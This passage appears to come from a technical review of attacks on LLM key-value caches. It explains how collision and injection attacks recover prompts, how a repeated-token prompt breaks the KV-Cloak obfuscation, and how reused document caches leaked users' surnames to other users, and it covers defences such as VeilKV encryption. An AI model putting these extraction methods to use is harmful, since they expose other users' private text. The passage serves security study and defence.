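where t is the threshold and r is the right token's place in the ranking. The attack must reject r − 1 wrong candidates before it reaches the right one, and each is a chance to stop too soon. The distances of wrong tokens roughly follow a normal distribution, so about 0.13% of them fall more than three standard deviations below the mean. If the right token is 64th in the list and always passes the test, the chance of success is 0.9987 multiplied by itself 63 times, or about 92%. That is lower than it looks. Twenty such tokens in a row would all come out right only about 18% of the time, although most tokens in ordinary text are easier to predict and rank higher.

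In the tuned version, which the paper calls Collision+, the attacker uses caches of known text to measure the distances of right and wrong tokens. The attacker then picks the threshold that best separates them for an assumed rank (8 in the main experiment). With matching weights, this raised the BERTScore to 1.000 on every tested layer of four models. The only lower scores were on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 0.983 for the middle layer and 0.996 for the last. One layer of the cache was therefore enough to recover almost every prompt in full.

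This extra knowledge is easy to get when the service runs an unmodified open model, since the attacker can probably generate the known caches on a private copy. It is harder to get when the service keeps its fine-tuned weights secret, because the attacker then has to send known prompts to the service and capture the caches they produce. Someone who stole a disk once can't do that, though a provider easily can.

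### When the weights only nearly match

The right token stands out because the attacker's copy of the model reproduces that token's captured entry almost exactly. An unrelated model's weights would produce different vectors for every token, often of a different length, so no token would match. Fine-tuning falls between these cases. It increases the right token's distance from the captured entry toward that of the other tokens, without necessarily eliminating the gap.

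Luo and colleagues ran the collision attack on the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, again with only the base model's weights. The BERTScores were:

| Attack | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, three standard deviations | 0.642 | 0.492 | 0.635 |
| Collision, tuned threshold | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |

A second run of the tuned attack gave 0.885, 0.251 and 0.829, so the pattern is stable, although the figure for the last layer varies between runs.

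Tuning helped on the first and last layers but halved the score on the middle one. The difference comes from the right token's assumed rank. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the right token's distance in the earlier example from 0.2 to 6. The original threshold of 5.5 would reject it, so the attacker raises the threshold to 7, two standard deviations below the mean. About 2.3% of wrong tokens pass this looser test. The attack rejects every wrong token ahead of the right one about 85% of the time if the right token is eighth in the list, but only about 5% of the time if it is 128th.

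When Luo and colleagues varied the assumed rank, the results suggested an actual rank of about 4 for the first layer, between 64 and 128 for the last, and more than 128 for the middle. No setting they tried for the middle layer beat the untuned attack. The recovered text was the same for all three layers, so the high ranks probably reflect earlier mistakes. Once the attack accepts a wrong word, the local model predicts the next one from a garbled sentence, so the right token ranks lower and another mistake becomes more likely.

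### Damaged and incomplete caches

Collision generally withstands random noise better than injection does. At a noise level that left LLaMA-3.2-1B unable to answer any SQuAD questions from its cache, the score for injection fell from 0.544 to 0.131, and the score for inversion of the first layer fell from 1.000 to 0.096. Untuned collision still scored 0.469 on the first layer, 0.651 on the middle layer and 0.672 on the last.

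The difference is plausible because the two attacks use the cache differently. In an injection attack, the model reads all the noisy entries together, and the errors build up from layer to layer. In a collision attack, the local copy computes each candidate's entry from clean text that the attacker has already recovered. Noise in the captured entry then adds a similar amount to every candidate's distance, so the right candidate often still has the smallest distance. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a version of this for hidden states, showing that recovery remains exact as long as the disturbance is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

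With noise on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, tuned collision fell to between 0.331 and 0.432, not much better than injection's 0.325.

Deleted entries should hinder collision more than injection. If the server has evicted a token from the captured layer, the attacker has no entry to compare against at that position and must guess the token, then check the guess against the next surviving entry. With 100 plausible candidates for each position, one gap means up to 10,000 combinations, and two gaps in a row mean up to a million. Injection needs no such search, because the model attends to whatever entries remain. Luo and colleagues report no test of collision on an evicted cache either. In the first layer, a dictionary would still identify each surviving token separately.

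### When asking is still worthwhile

The three attacks compare as follows:

| | Inversion | Collision | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers needed | The first | Any one | All |
| Weights needed | Token table and first-layer matrices | The service's model or its base model | The service's model or its base model |
| Computation | One calculation per token | Up to thousands of trials per token | A short prefill and the answer |
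| Result | Exact, mainly with multi-head attention | Nearly exact with a tuned threshold and matching weights | Partial copy or paraphrase |
| Random noise | Fails at moderate levels | Usually survives best | Usually degrades badly |

The number of layers each attack needs matters in practice. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one of the 32 layers takes up about 4 MB of the 130 MB cached for a 1,000-token prompt, so an eavesdropper who intercepts a fragment of a transfer may be able to run a collision attack but not an injection attack.

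Injection needs every layer of the cache, so an attacker who can run it can also run collision on the first layer. Even on the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, where injection looks strongest, it scored 0.610, while collision on the first layer scored 0.642 untuned and 0.894 tuned. Injection did beat collision on the middle layer, which scored at most 0.492, but an attacker who has only that layer cannot run injection.

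Injection rarely recovers more of the text for an attacker who has the complete cache and enough time. Its main advantage is speed. A provider with thousands of stored caches could use injection to check each one for mentions of a particular company, then run the slower attack on the few that match. Injection is also the only one of the three attacks that works without reading the stored vectors, so a customer who can only type prompts can still use it if the server places another user's vectors in the model's context.

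## A defence that hid the cache from the model, and how it was broken

The inversion, collision and injection attacks all use the keys and values as the model computed them. Luo and colleagues therefore built a defence, KV-Cloak, that changes these numbers before they leave the protected hardware. The server keeps a few secret matrices to restore them, and a copy of the model without those matrices produces only noise. KV-Cloak withstood every attack its designers tried, but in November 2026 Yi and colleagues broke it with a prompt that repeats a single token.

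### Marking, shuffling and mixing a block

KV-Cloak protects each block of the cache separately. For one attention head, the keys in a block form a table K with one row per token. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, at vLLM's default block size, that is 16 rows of 128 numbers. Instead of K, the server stores

K′ = SP(K + A)M

and it treats the values the same way. The steps, from the inside out, are:

1. A adds very large numbers, the marker, to one row.
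2. P puts the rows in a random order, which is new for every block.
3. S replaces each row with a different combination of all the rows.
4. M mixes the numbers within each row.

For example, a block might have two tokens whose keys are the single numbers 2 and 7. This example leaves out M. The marker adds 100 to the first row, which gives 102 and 7, and the shuffle happens to swap them. If S replaces the two rows with their sum and their difference, the server stores 109 and −95, which resemble neither key. To undo this, the server halves the sum and the difference of the stored numbers, which gives 7 and 102. No real key is close to 102, so the second row must contain the marker, and subtracting 100 leaves 7 and 2.

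The keys come back in a different order, but this doesn't change the result of attention. Each key already encodes its position through its rotation, and attention adds up weighted values, so the total is the same in any order as long as the keys and values are reordered in the same way. The server therefore never needs to record P.

M costs almost nothing while the model runs, because the designers fold it into the weights beforehand. They multiply the model's key matrix by M, so that the model produces transformed keys directly, and adjust the query matrix to compensate. The attention scores stay the same:

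(q(M⁻¹)ᵀ)(kM)ᵀ = q(M⁻¹)ᵀMᵀkᵀ = q(MM⁻¹)ᵀkᵀ = qkᵀ

If keys and queries were single numbers, M = 2 would turn a key of 4 into 8 and a query of 3 into 1.5, and their product would still be 12. For the values, the designers use a second matrix and cancel it in the weights that process the attention output. They estimate that folding cuts the extra arithmetic from 7.1% to 0.83% of the computation needed to recompute the block.

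Folding M into the key weights limits the choice of M in a way that later helped the attackers. After applying the key matrix, the model rotates each key according to its position, so applying M before the rotation must give the same result as applying it after. Rotations in the same plane meet this condition, because turning by 30 degrees and then by 20 is the same as turning by 20 and then by 30. M can therefore only rotate, and possibly stretch, the pairs of numbers that the position encoding rotates.

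Luo and colleagues first considered a simpler scheme, K′ = SKM, but rejected it. An attacker who can send chosen texts and see the resulting caches could subtract one stored block from another, which leaves S(K₁ − K₂)M. With enough of these differences, the attacker could work out S and M. The fresh shuffle should prevent this, because the attacker no longer knows which row belongs to which token. Luo and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try all b! orders of a block with b rows.

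Sixteen rows can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders. This would be a serious obstacle, but a 128-bit cryptographic key has far more possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A block of 64 rows has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

### How KV-Cloak did in its designers' tests

On LLaMA-3.2-1B, KV-Cloak reduced the BERTScore of the injection attack from 0.544 to 0.079. The collision attack with a tuned threshold had recovered the prompts almost perfectly, but with KV-Cloak its score fell to 0.051. Both scores are about what a random string would get.

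The defence also barely changed the models' accuracy. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, each of the six models scored the same with and without the defence, to three decimal places. Scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, changed by at most 0.006.

Yi and colleagues later ran a stricter check, comparing the model's next-token predictions with those of an unprotected run. With 32-bit numbers, about 99% of the predictions agreed, except where a block contained both real text and padding. With bf16, a common 16-bit format, only 172 of 18,060 agreed. Rounding is a likely cause. The format keeps only two or three significant digits, and S spreads the huge marker over every row, so the much smaller numbers of the real keys can get lost. Such errors may not change which answer a model picks in an exam, so they could easily go undetected in a benchmark.

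Luo and colleagues measured speed with a simple program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that ran the steps one after another. KV-Cloak took 15.41 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of the time the model needed for prefill. AES, the standard cipher, took 3,020.9 milliseconds per gigabyte, nearly as long as prefill. This result was a large part of their case against encryption.

### Why random noise protects so little

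The designers also compared KV-Cloak with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that an observer cannot easily tell two inputs apart. The parameter ε sets how much protection the noise provides. For any two inputs x and x′ that the noise should make hard to distinguish, and any set of outputs O, the method guarantees that

P(O | x) ≤ e^ε × P(O | x′) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure, here 10⁻⁵. With ε = 1, an output can be at most about 2.7 times as likely for one input as for the other, apart from that allowance. A larger ε means less noise and a weaker guarantee.

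Luo and colleagues limited the size of the keys and values, added the noise and measured the effect on LLaMA-3.2-1B:

| Protection | MMLU | SQuAD | Injection BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.544 |
| Noise, ε = 10⁹ | 0.299 | 0.443 | 0.524 |
| Noise, ε = 10⁸ | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.393 |
| Noise, ε = 10⁷ | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.131 |
| KV-Cloak | 0.335 | 0.458 | 0.079 |

None of the noise levels both protects the user and leaves the model useful. At ε = 10⁸, injection still scored 0.393, and the tuned collision attack scored at least 0.973 on every layer tested. The MMLU score of 0.262 is barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers. The formal guarantee is also too weak to matter, since e to the power of 10⁸ has more than 43 million digits. Luo and colleagues chose ε = 10⁸ for their main comparison because the smaller values they tried, from 1 to 10⁷, ruined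 the model's answers.

### A prompt that makes every row the same

KV-Cloak generates a new shuffle for every block, but Yi and colleagues found that the released program creates its other secrets (S, M and the marker) once and reuses them for all later blocks. Anyone who works them out from one block can use them on the rest.

The server can choose from b! orders, but an attacker has to deal only with the different tables they produce, and the number of those depends on the text. If the four tokens in a four-row block all differ, the 24 possible orders give 24 different tables. If the prompt is one token repeated, all four rows have the same first-layer values, because these depend only on the token. Without a marker, all 24 orders would then give the same table.

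With the marker, one row stands out. Suppose the value in each row is 5 and the marker adds 100 to one of them. The shuffle can then produce only four results:

(105, 5, 5, 5), (5, 105, 5, 5), (5, 5, 105, 5) and (5, 5, 5, 105)

S mixes the rows before the server stores them, but always in the same way, so there are still only four different stored blocks. For a block of 16 rows, the number of different stored blocks falls from 21 trillion to 16.

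Luo and colleagues introduced the marker partly because they foresaw that repeated tokens would make the shuffle invisible. But marking a single row raises the number of possible results only from 1 to b. Marking more rows, each with different numbers, would raise it further. In a four-row block, two marked rows would give 12 results and three would give all 24. Yi and colleagues derive the general formula for these counts but do not test whether such a marker would make the scheme safe.

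With so few results, the attacker can recover the secrets using ordinary algebra. Subtracting the second of the four results from the first cancels the text and leaves only the marker, as (100, −100, 0, 0). With S included, the difference is the marker multiplied by the difference between two columns of S. To keep rounding errors small, KV-Cloak uses matrices whose columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The difference between any two columns therefore has length √2. The attacker can use this length to work out the size of the marker and then the columns themselves.

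The attacker can find M because they can compute the repeated token's original vector from the public weights. An unrestricted matrix of this type for 128 numbers has 8,128 free parameters, far more than a single known vector could determine. KV-Cloak's default M has only 64 angles, one for each pair of numbers, and the attacker can find each angle by comparing its pair before and after the transformation. The model does not rotate values by position, so the designers could have used a less restricted matrix for them, but the released program uses paired rotations for both keys and values.

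An attacker who has the secrets can remove them from another user's block. The attacker still doesn't know the marker's position, but there are only 16 to try. The attacker can then use the dictionary of first-layer values to identify the token in each row.

### Every token, but not in order

Yi and colleagues used this attack to recover every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They left out any incomplete block at the end of a prompt, which can contain up to 15 tokens. They tested the eleven models in thirteen configurations, because one model also ran with blocks of 8 and 32 tokens. The attack also worked when M was part of the model's weights and when the cache came from a running vLLM server.

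The attack recovers the order of the blocks and the tokens in each one, but not the order of tokens within a block. For a subset of 602 prompts, Yi and colleagues used a small language model to arrange the tokens into the most probable sequence. They then compared the result with the original prompt using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity was 0.947, where 1 is a perfect match.

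That figure overstates the quality of the reconstruction. Putting each block's tokens in a random order already gave a similarity of 0.817, so much of the score comes from having the right words. The language model put 28.6% of the tokens in the right position and reconstructed only one of the 602 prompts exactly. A stronger model might do better, since this one has only half a billion parameters. Sol, a GPT model, reconstructed four prompts exactly, even though it received each prompt's tokens in one list instead of block by block.

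For many secrets, the order of the tokens hardly matters. A block that contains a surname and the word "diabetes" reveals a good deal even when jumbled. Yi and colleagues also made up 100 requests that each contained a private value, such as a password, a card number or a medical record number. The attacker knew the rest of the request and had a list of 100 candidates for the value. The right candidate ranked first in 95 cases and tied with one other in the remaining five, for an expected accuracy of 97.5%.

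An attacker who has such a list already knows a lot about the victim. Without one, the jumbled digits of a card number would leave a great many possible numbers.

### What the attacker needs

Like the dictionary attack on an unprotected first layer, this attack needs the victim's stored blocks and the model's original weights. The attacker must also send a prompt to the service and read the protected blocks it produces, while the server is using the same secrets for the victim.

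Yi and colleagues give the example of an infrastructure operator who can read the server's pool of caches. This operator could probably meet the extra requirement by opening a customer account. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services would use the same secrets to protect several customers.

KV-Cloak was supposed to withstand this kind of attack. Luo and colleagues had claimed it was secure against attackers who choose their own text, which their main adversary, the service provider, can easily do.

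Replacing the secrets makes an earlier solution useless. When Yi and colleagues changed S, M and the marker but kept the old solution, they recovered only 0.412% of the tokens. Solving for the new secrets brought recovery back to 100%. Solving for them took less than two seconds on the two small models they timed, so changing the secrets every hour would give little protection against an operator who can keep sending prompts.

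Giving each customer separate secrets would help more, because the attacker's own blocks would then reveal nothing about anyone else's secrets. However, customers could no longer share protected blocks, so the service would lose some of the savings from caching. Luo and colleagues had called efficient key rotation essential for long-running services but left it to future work.

Yi and colleagues sent the developers of KV-Cloak a detailed report on November 3, 2026, and the developers confirmed the vulnerability on November 17.

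### What a failed attack can show

Three particular attacks failed in Luo and colleagues' tests, with scores near zero, but the information was still there, because the server has to be able to restore the keys and values.

An attacker may be able to use algebra to recover the contents of a cache that the model cannot interpret. The model needs each vector in the coordinates it learned in training, so even a simple rotation can turn its answers into nonsense. The algebraic attack needs only regularities that persist from block to block, and KV-Cloak's fixed linear steps leave many of these in place. A low BERTScore for the injection attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is safe.

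The same mistake affects other schemes that rely on the number of possible orders. *PermLLM* (2024) describes a method for running a model while the user and the model's owner hide their data from each other. It argues that shuffling the attention scores is secure because there are more than 32!, or over 2¹¹⁷, possible orders.

Yi and colleagues tried repeated tokens on *PermLLM* and on a scheme from Thomas and colleagues that shuffles the tokens. In both, the number of distinguishable row arrangements fell to the number of rows. *PermLLM* also shuffles the numbers within each row, which hides this effect, but sorting those numbers reveals it. This suggests that both designs may be vulnerable, but Yi and colleagues did not recover any prompts from them.

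### Encryption and its cost

Encryption removes these regularities. When a server encrypts with AES and uses a fresh number each time, identical blocks produce outputs that look unrelated. The attacker then learns nothing useful by subtracting one output from another, however often the prompt repeats a token.

Yi and colleagues propose replacing KV-Cloak with VeilKV, which uses authenticated encryption. The server encrypts the stored bytes and adds a tag, a short code computed from the encrypted bytes and a secret key. If someone alters the bytes or presents them as belonging to another user, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects them. VeilKV ties each user's private text to its owner, the request and the current version of the key. It stores only one copy of text that several users may share, such as the service's own instructions.

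In tests with vLLM, the model's predictions from restored caches exactly matched those of an unprotected run. The system also rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter or misuse stored data.

The prototype is slow, however. Yi and colleagues measured these median times with LLaMA-3.1-8B, using KV-Cloak without folded weights:

| | KV-Cloak, all lengths | VeilKV, 32–63 tokens | VeilKV, 512–767 tokens |
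|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the cache | 32–33 ms | 103 ms | 555 ms |
| Restore the cache | 50–52 ms | 37 ms | 494 ms |

At first, this seems to support the claim that encryption is too slow. The test used 32-bit numbers, so a prompt of 512 to 767 tokens had a cache of 134 to 201 MB. Protecting it took the equivalent of 2.8 to 4.1 seconds per gigabyte, compared with the roughly 3 seconds that Luo and colleagues had measured for AES.

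The cipher probably accounts for little of that time. At the 4 to 8 GB per second that Cao gives for AES on one processor core, encrypting the longer prompts' caches would take 17 to 50 of the 555 milliseconds. Part of the rest is spent moving the data from the GPU to the main processor, which is necessary anyway when a cache is sent to a storage pool. KV-Cloak's times do not include this transfer because it ran entirely on the GPU.

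Restoring a cache is only useful if it is faster than recomputing it, so encryption time has to be compared with prefill time. Prefill took 3,438.5 milliseconds per gigabyte in Luo and colleagues' test, so AES at the speed they measured would cancel most of the benefit of caching. At Cao's speed, encrypting a gigabyte would take 125 to 250 milliseconds, or about 4% to 7% of the prefill time. That is still 8 to 16 times as long as KV-Cloak would take, but Luo and colleagues had reported a factor of almost 200. Cao's figure is a rough estimate for the cipher alone, and a complete system would be slower.

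Measurements of confidential GPUs also suggest that the cipher is not the main obstacle. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that confidential mode on Nvidia's B300 increased the delay in restoring a cache by 131%. When they turned off one scheduling option in vLLM, the increase fell to 2%. The option is supposed to save time by overlapping data transfers with other work, but in confidential mode the transfers have to wait for one another.

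Yin and Wang tested how much the cipher mattered by disabling the processor's special instructions for AES, and the transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. Disabling only the fastest variants of these instructions reduced the speed by 3.4%, so a faster cipher would hardly have helped. Tan and colleagues had attributed the slowdown they saw on the older H100 to the processor's encryption speed. Yin and Wang work at Phala, a confidential computing company, and many of their figures come from single runs, but the effects are large.

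*Here is a GIFT* (2026), which describes a system for keeping users' data apart on a GPU, still counts encrypting a large cache as a significant overhead. The system avoids encryption by moving caches that do not fit on the GPU into protected main memory, where the serving software cannot read them. This would not be enough to protect a cache pool that many machines share over a network.

The evidence so far suggests that simple implementations of encryption are too slow for a busy service, but that a carefully built one could probably keep most of the benefit of caching. This is a narrower claim than the one Luo and colleagues made.

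LMCache's encryption does not hide the names of the stored objects, which include a customer identifier and a fingerprint of the content. Cao notes that someone who can read the storage could see which customers had stored the same text without decrypting any of it.

Encryption also stops protecting a block once the server decrypts it for the model. VeilKV checks who owns a private block before releasing it, and shares between users only the text at the start of the prompt, before any user's own words. A server that reuses a document from the middle of someone's prompt lacks this safeguard, because the document's vectors may already contain traces of what that person wrote.

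## A name that leaked through a reused document

The attacks described so far need a copy of the victim's cache. In October 2026, Taiga Ikeda, Daisuke Miyashita and Jun Deguchi of the memory maker Kioxia reported a leak that needs only an ordinary request. *KV-Repurpose* presents their test system for reusing the stored vectors of documents in new prompts. While developing it, they noticed that the model occasionally repeated text that had come before a document in an earlier prompt, even though they had reused only the document's vectors. They then tested 100 family names, and the model revealed 35 of them.

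The leak depends on how a server with position-independent caching finds a stored document, moves it into a new prompt and repairs it there.

### Finding a document and moving it

If 100 requests put different text in front of the same 64,000-token document, a server with prefix caching may store 100 cached copies of the document, while position-independent caching needs only one. Ikeda and colleagues simulated a workload in which a few documents were far more popular than the rest and 80% of the requests began with their own timestamp. A 30 GB position-independent cache supplied 63.9% of the tokens, and a prefix cache of the same size supplied 3.3%.

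To find the document again, the server needs a fingerprint that does not depend on the text before it. Ordonez and Parnell (2026), in *MiniPIC*, add this to vLLM with a special separator token. A block of tokens x that starts with the separator gets the fingerprint

h = H(h₀, x)

where H is the hash function and h₀ is a constant that is the same for every request. The document's later blocks continue the chain from there, so all its fingerprints depend on the document alone. A second special token, which goes before the user's question, does the opposite and makes the fingerprint depend on the whole prompt.

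With such a fingerprint, the server can no longer check what preceded the document when the model computed its vectors. With prefix caching, a request finds the vectors computed after "My name is Sato" only if it also begins with "My name is Sato", so the sender already knows the name. Without the prefix match, someone has to make sure that nothing private preceded the document, and Ordonez and Parnell leave this to whoever builds the prompts. Their procedure runs each document through the model as a separate request, but the engine does not check that users follow it or put the special tokens in the right places.

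The server also has to correct the rotation that encodes each key's position. Suppose that the model turns one pair of numbers in a key by 10 degrees per position. A token stored at position 5 then has a key turned by 50 degrees. If the document starts 20 positions later in the new prompt, the token is at position 25 and needs 250 degrees, so the server turns the key by another 200. In general, with k for the unrotated key and R(n) for the rotation at position n,

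R(n − m) R(m) k = R(n) k

moves a key from position m to position n. This becomes awkward when two users need the same document at different positions at the same moment, since one block of memory cannot hold both versions. Both *MiniPIC* and *KV-Repurpose* therefore store the keys unrotated and apply the right rotation when they reuse them.

None of this affects what the vectors contain from the text that originally came before the document. The correction changes only the position.

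### Recomputing a fraction of the tokens

A document that has moved still has vectors from its old context. CacheBlend, the system that Yao and colleagues built, repairs some of them:

1. The server loads the stored vectors and corrects their positions.
2. In an early layer, it recomputes the vectors of all tokens for the new prompt and compares them with the stored ones.
3. It selects the tokens that differ most, and in the next layer recomputes only those.
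4. It narrows the selection from layer to layer, until it has recomputed about 15% of the tokens on average.

With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the model recomputes about 600 per layer and uses the stored vectors for the other 3,400. The selection works because a token that differs strongly in one layer usually differs strongly in the next. In tests on four datasets, CacheBlend produced the first token 2.2 to 3.3 times as fast as a full prefill, and its quality scores were at most 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

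*EPIC* uses a simpler rule and recomputes only the first few tokens of each separately processed chunk, always fewer than 32. These tokens attract far too much attention in the combined prompt because the model computed them as though they opened the text. Recomputing 16 tokens of a 512-token chunk means recomputing about 3% of it. Another version puts four dummy tokens in front of each chunk when it is first processed, then discards their vectors. The dummies absorb the excess attention, so nothing needs recomputing later.

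The methods in *EPIC* and in Yao and colleagues' paper were designed to preserve accuracy, not privacy. Both papers tested whether the model still answered questions correctly with most of the old vectors in place, and it usually did. Those old vectors make a leak possible.

### How the name gets into the document

Suppose a user writes "My name is Sato" and then pastes a page from a company handbook. The server stores only the page's vectors for reuse. The stored segment has no token for the name, but above the first layer, the vectors for words on the page, such as "holiday" and "office", may still contain traces of it.

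When another user sends the same page and asks "What is my name?", the model searches its context for a name. The new prompt doesn't contain one, so the closest match may be the trace in the handbook's vectors. The model cannot detect that this trace came from someone else's prompt.

Such a trace could be very weak in each token and still have an effect. For example, every value vector in the page might contain the same small component for the name, of size 0.02, along with unrelated content of size 1 that points in a different direction for each token. A token in the question that spreads its attention evenly over 400 of these vectors receives their average. In that average, the name's component is still 0.02, but the unrelated content mostly cancels out, leaving about 1/√400 = 0.05. The name's component is now two fifths the size of the unrelated content, up from a fiftieth. Real vectors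 are less tidy, and Ikeda and colleagues did not trace how the name reached the answer, so this is only one plausible route.

### One hundred family names

Ikeda and colleagues ran the test with 50 common American and 50 common Japanese family names on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 100 billion parameters.

For each name, they first sent a prompt that began with "My name is" and the name. A delimiter, which marks the edge of a reusable segment, separated this from the document that followed. The prompt ended with a request to "remind my name" and to say it after the word "[Answer]". They report that the reusable cache came only from the document.

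The second prompt started with the same document, and the server used the stored vectors for it. The rest of the prompt was a question about the document and another request for the user's name, which this prompt did not contain. The researchers tested each name three times and counted it as leaked if the model gave it correctly at least once. Of the 100 names, 35 leaked. When they built the caches without the sentence that contained the name, none leaked.

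At least 32 of the correct names must have come from the stored vectors, because guessing could account for three at most. A model with no information about the names that always answered "Smith" would be right for one name in the hundred, or for up to three if it made a different guess in each of the three attempts.

The 35% figure is rough because it comes from only 100 names. Its 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 26% to 45%, and that accounts only for chance in this one setup. Ikeda and colleagues do not report the document's length or topic, or whether the rate changed with a different document. Using a different document could shift the rate by more than chance would.

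### How often a single attempt works

The figure of 35% also overstates how often one question gets an answer, because each name had three chances. If every attempt had the same probability p of success, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.35

which gives p ≈ 0.13. The model would then reveal the name about once in seven or eight attempts.

Some names were probably easier to recover than others, however. The paper reports only how many names came back, so the success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 12% to 35%. It would be 12% if each of the 35 recovered names came back in only one of its three attempts, for 35 successes in 300 attempts, and 35% if each came back in all three.

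An attacker can usually repeat a question, so success in at least one of several attempts is partly a fair measure of the danger. But the attacker also has to recognize the right answer. The name stands out if the model says it doesn't know in the failed attempts, but if those attempts produce other surnames, the attacker has three candidates and no way to choose among them. Ikeda and colleagues do not describe the failed answers.

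### The request inside the first prompt

The wording of the first prompt makes the result harder to interpret. The request for the name came after the document but before the closing delimiter. Ikeda and colleagues explain elsewhere that the server stores whatever lies between two delimiters. By that description, the stored segment would have contained both the document and the request. Yet they write that they created the cache only from the document, and in the second prompt only the document lies between the delimiters.

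If the server reused only the document's vectors, the request in the first prompt did not affect them, because it came after the document. In that case, the name leaked through a text unrelated to names, and the same could happen with any handbook or web page.

If the server also reused the request's vectors, the experiment made a leak much more likely. To process "say my name after [Answer]", the model has to look up the name, which copies information about it into the vectors of those words. By the last token of the request, the model is about to write the name, so the vectors there could hold a strong trace of it. A normal document contains no such request, so the leak might be limited to texts that refer back to the user, such as a form letter with "the customer named above" or a template that asks the model to address the user by name.

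The description of the second prompt favors the first reading. A server that looks up segments by their exact text would not have matched the document alone with the document plus the request. But a server that matches smaller blocks could have, and the paper doesn't explain the matching in enough detail to rule that out. Repeating the test without the request in the first prompt would settle the question.

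### From a surname to a secret

The experiment used one model, one kind of secret and one way of asking. Common surnames are close to the easiest secret to recover, because the model has already learned them and gives them a high probability after "my name is". The stored vectors need to supply only about 12 bits of information to single out one of 4,000 equally common surnames. Getting every digit of a random 16-digit number right takes about 53 bits, so a trace that is enough to recover "Tanaka" may be useless for recovering a card number. Diagnoses may be more like surnames, since the number of common ones is limited, but nobody has tested that.

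The test did not involve an adversary, however. Ikeda and colleagues came across the effect while developing a storage system, and they say a detailed study of cache security is outside the scope of their paper. They played both users and asked in a fixed way. An attacker could try many phrasings, or choose a document whose vectors happen to preserve the earlier text well.

Such an attacker could be an ordinary customer with no access to the cache or the model's weights. The customer would only have to send the same document as the victim, word for word, and read the answer. The attack would work only if the server shared document caches between users and had computed the document's vectors during the victim's request, where the document followed the victim's own words.

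Even then, only one person per stored document is at risk. The traces come from whoever sent the document when the server had no copy of it, and everyone after that reuses the same vectors. In a company where all staff ask about the same handbook, a trace of the first employee's prompt could stay in the cache for as long as people keep asking about it often. The attacker could not choose the victim, though, and might not find out who it was.

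### Servers that store what they compute along the way

Ikeda and colleagues recognized the danger and designed their system to avoid it. In some other systems, the server can store a document's vectors while answering a user. Yao and colleagues' CacheBlend, for example, computes any vectors missing for a chunk while it handles the request, then saves them to memory or disk for later.

LMCache's *Blending* documentation gives an example for an older version of the software. The first prompt contains a system instruction, three chunks of text and a final line from the user. LMCache stores the three chunks and reuses them in a different order in a second prompt. In the first prompt, the model computed the second chunk's vectors with the first chunk already in context, and the third chunk's with both. If the first chunk were one customer's contract and the third a public price list, the price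 list's vectors could carry traces of the contract. The user's line doesn't affect the stored vectors because it comes after all three chunks.

In practice, the user's words often come before the document, because earlier turns of a conversation usually precede newly retrieved documents. *Accelerating OpenClaw Agents with CacheBlend* (Chen, 2026) describes an LMCache demonstration that deliberately places the user's question between the system instruction and the document. On the second question, CacheBlend took 98% of the prompt from the cache, compared with 48% for prefix caching, and cut the wait for the first token from 4.1 to 2.3 seconds. If the document's vectors came from the first turn, as the description suggests, the model computed them with the first question ahead of the document in the prompt. Both questions came from the same demonstration, so nothing leaked to a stranger, but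 the text was in the same order as in the name experiment.

An operator has to turn this kind of reuse on. According to LMCache's current documentation, the operator does this by selecting a separate "blend" engine when starting the server. LMCache presents the engine as a way to speed up work with many documents, so the services most likely to choose it are those whose users share a collection of texts.

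### Whether recomputation would remove the name

*KV-Repurpose* recomputes none of the reused vectors, so its result does not apply directly to CacheBlend. Recomputation may help, because CacheBlend recomputes the tokens whose stored vectors differ most from what they should be in the new prompt, and a token with a strong trace of somebody's name is likely to be among them.

A faint trace in every token would mostly remain, because the server recomputes only 15% of them. Even recomputed tokens can regain the trace, because a token in the middle of a document attends to the tokens before it, and most of those still have their old vectors. Zhang and colleagues planted text to steer other users' answers and found that it often kept its influence even when the server recomputed half of the reused tokens. But their text was optimized for this purpose, and a name that a user happens to mention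 is not.

As of early December 2026, no later study appears to have measured the name leak in another model or tested it with partial recomputation. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark that compares methods of reusing caches, leaves security and privacy to future work. The closest study is *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026), which examines whether an agent serving several clients carries one client's goals into its decisions for another through the cache, without anyone attacking it. It does not test whether the model can name a person from a reused document. The 35% rate therefore rests on a single appendix of about a page.

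### Building the cache from the document alone

To prevent this leak, Ikeda and colleagues compute the reusable vectors in a separate request. When a user asks about a document that is not in the cache, a program in front of the server first sends the document with a fixed system instruction and nothing from the user. The server stores the resulting vectors and reuses them when the program sends the user's full prompt. As in *EPIC*, the document's vectors therefore cannot carry traces of any user's words.

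This requires one extra request per document, and only when the document is not yet in the cache. The model still processes the document only once. The extra work is processing the fixed instruction, then storing the vectors and loading them again before the server can begin the user's answer. The first user waits a little longer, and later users notice no difference. Ikeda and colleagues knew they could avoid the extra request by storing the document during the user's own request, but decided against it because of the leak.

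Processing documents separately also lowers accuracy on questions that require several documents, because the vectors for each document contain nothing about the others. On QASPER, a set of questions about single research papers, the model scored 0.42 with both reused vectors and a full prefill. When the answer required several documents, reusing vectors lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.60 on HotpotQA and from 0.80 to 0.50 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Storing vectors from live requests would probably not avoid this, because the documents that came first in the old prompt would often differ from those in the new one. A server could instead store each document alone and recompute the vectors for some of its tokens for each prompt. It would then have to discard the recomputed vectors after the answer, because they contain traces of the current user's text.

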